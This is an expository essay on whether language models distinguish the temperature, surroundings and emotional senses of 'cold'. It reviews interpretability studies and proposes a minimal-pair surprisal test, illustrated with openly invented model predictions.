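*MoVE* (Yangyan Li, 2026) examines "cold" in a modified transformer that stores 16 extra vectors for every token, which attention can draw on. At each layer, the model computes a weight between 0 and 2 for each vector, depending on the context. Li compared these weights across three sentences, two using a word in the same sense and one using it in a different sense. If the weights depend on meaning, they should differ more between senses than within one.

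The average difference for "bank" in a full paragraph was 0.104 between its two meanings and 0.051 within one meaning. Even in short sentences, the difference for "watch" was 0.162 between the noun and the verb and 0.074 within one meaning. The difference between "cold" meaning a low temperature and "cold" meaning emotionally distant was only marginally larger than the difference between two uses with the same meaning, whatever the length of the context. Li suggests that the model may treat the abstract use as an extension of the physical one, but calls such interpretations preliminary.

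One would also expect this result if these weights hardly depended on the sense of "cold". With only three sentences for each context length, a marginal difference could easily be chance. Cold soup and a cold morning both have a low temperature, but if one control sentence was about soup and the other about a morning, the difference between them would include the distinction between objects and surroundings. The metaphorical use would then seem less distinct by comparison. The weights also affect only one part of the network, and Li did not measure whether the model's predictions after "cold" differed.

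In an earlier study, *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, Misra and Rayz (2021) tested temperature words only as descriptions of surroundings. They used a version of RoBERTa trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave it a sentence stating a temperature, such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room", and asked whether it followed that the room was freezing, cold, cool, warm or hot. They tested 13,410 pairs of sentences. These are the probabilities that the second sentence follows, for two of the stated temperatures.

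| Stated temperature | freezing | cold | cool | warm | hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees in the bedroom | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 70 degrees in the living room | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.928 | 0.902 | 0.713 |

"Hot" behaved roughly like "very warm". In an old proposal by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, "very" squares the degree to which a description applies, so something that is warm to degree 0.9 is very warm to degree 0.81. Misra and Rayz looked for the power λ that gave the best fit in

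score(hot) ≈ score(warm)^λ,

and found a value close to 2. The model was less reliable in Celsius, where it leaned more towards "cold" than "hot" at 50 degrees. When the sentence gave no unit, the scores resembled those for Fahrenheit.

All these sentences were about rooms or the outdoors. The same design could compare surroundings with objects, since 70 degrees Fahrenheit is comfortable for a living room but cold for coffee. A difference in the scores would not by itself show that "cold" has two senses, because people also have different standards for cold coffee and cold beer, even though both are objects they touch.

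In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied how models arrange temperature words. They calculated a vector for each of 18 words or phrases about water, including "icy water", "cold water" and "boiling water", and for each Celsius temperature from −20 to 110. They compared the steps between vectors. For example, if the step from icy to boiling water resembles the step from cold to hot water, the corresponding steps between Celsius temperatures should resemble each other.

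In a small Gemma model, the rank correlation between the pattern for water words and the pattern for Celsius temperatures was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when the researchers shuffled the temperatures assigned to the water words. Two larger models gave similar results. But a step from one water word to another and the matching step in Celsius pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07. The models therefore arranged the two sets in similar ways but did not use a common direction for "warmer".

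This is relevant to the dispute about metaphor because a mapping from temperature to friendliness could also consist of a similar arrangement of vectors. Cowley and colleagues found such similarities for three metaphors, including arguments as war, even though they calculated the vectors from literal uses. They did not test friendliness as warmth, and they used "cold" only to describe water. Their method could compare "icy", "cold", "cool" and "warm" as descriptions of water, weather and replies, but it would not show whether the model uses the arrangement when it predicts a word, which they leave open.

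### A three-way test

Matched sentences offer a more direct way to study predictions. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* used surprisal to compare figurative and literal uses of the same phrase, such as words that "hung in the air" and a banner that did. The banner sentence adds "suspended by wires", so the pair also differs in topic. A test of "cold" could keep the sentences closer together and include all three uses:

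- His soup was cold, so he
- The morning was cold, so he
- His reply was cold, so he

Each sentence has a second version with a neutral adjective, such as "ordinary", which fits all three nouns. The researchers would measure the probabilities of "heated", "dressed" and "apologised" after each of the six sentences.

The next table shows invented predictions for three imaginary models. Each cell gives the percentages for "heated", "dressed" and "apologised", in that order, and no other words can follow. All three models make the same predictions after "ordinary".

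| Subject | "ordinary" | "cold", association model | "cold", two-way model | "cold", three-way model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 60 / 20 / 20 | 67.5 / 22.5 / 10 | 67.5 / 22.5 / 10 | 80 / 10 / 10 |
| morning | 20 / 60 / 20 | 22.5 / 67.5 / 10 | 22.5 / 67.5 / 10 | 10 / 80 / 10 |
| reply | 20 / 20 / 60 | 30 / 30 / 40 | 10 / 10 / 80 | 10 / 10 / 80 |

The association model links "cold" to words for heating and dressing, whatever the noun. Replacing "ordinary" with "cold" multiplies the probability of each of these words relative to "apologised" by 2.25. The two-way model distinguishes low temperature from unfriendliness but treats soup and mornings alike. The three-way model makes different predictions for objects, surroundings and people.

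All three models give the highest probability to the expected word in every sentence, so a test that counted correct predictions would not distinguish them. The difference of differences does. For soup and morning, the change that "cold" makes to "heated" differs by

D(heated) = ln(80/60) − ln(10/20) ≈ 0.98

in the three-way model. The corresponding value for "dressed" is −0.98. Subtracting the second from the first gives a score of 1.96 nats and removes the effect of probabilities having to sum to one. The other comparisons work in the same way.

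| Comparison | Continuations | Association model | Two-way model | Three-way model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup and morning | heated, dressed | 0 | 0 | 1.96 |
| soup and reply | heated, apologised | 0 | 1.79 | 1.96 |
| morning and reply | dressed, apologised | 0 | 1.79 | 1.96 |

An experiment with only soup and replies could not reliably distinguish the two-way model from the three-way model, because both score high there. Comparing soup with morning is more informative. A full test would need dozens of nouns for each use and several continuations. It should also test people first, since some might eat the soup cold or ignore the reply.

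### Frequency, fixed phrases and a single sense of temperature

The frequency of the continuations cancels out, but the frequency of the adjectives may still matter. "Ordinary" is less common than "cold", and a model may have learned less about what follows it, so the test should include neutral adjectives about as common as "cold". Misra and Rayz faced a similar problem when they looked for an opposite of "freezing". They tried "scorching", "blistering" and "balmy", but these words differed too much from "freezing" in frequency.

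Familiar combinations such as "cold soup" are a bigger problem. The researchers should count how often each noun occurs with "cold" in a large collection of text and report the scores for common combinations separately from those for rare ones, such as "The vestibule was cold". If the scores fell to zero for the rare ones, the model would probably have learned particular combinations rather than a use of "cold" that extends to new nouns. The test should exclude expressions such as "cold snap" and "cold shoulder".

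The topic varies less if every sentence has the same introduction, such as "It was early morning, and he was answering a letter over a bowl of soup." Words about food, time and correspondence then come before every version, so the model has to use the subject of "was cold" to tell the versions apart.

Even with these controls, a positive score for soup and morning would not show that the model has two separate senses of low temperature. One sense might be enough, combined with the knowledge that people can heat soup but not a morning. To check this, researchers could replace "cold" with a number that means the same in both sentences, as in "His soup was at forty degrees Fahrenheit, so he" and "The morning was at forty degrees Fahrenheit, so he". If the number produced as high a score as "cold", there would be no need to assume separate senses for objects and surroundings. If "cold" produced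 a clearly higher score, the word would be contributing something beyond low temperature, although the somewhat unnatural wording of the second sentence could also lower the score for the number.

The metaphorical use allows a different check, because "The guard was cold" can mean that the guard felt cold or was unfriendly. The noun is the same in both readings, so an earlier sentence has to settle the sense, such as "The guard had stood in the wind all night" or "The guard had ignored every visitor's greeting." If a model tracks the sense, replacing the neutral adjective "tired" with "cold" should raise the probability of "shivered" relative to "apologised" more after the sentence about the wind than after the one about the greetings.
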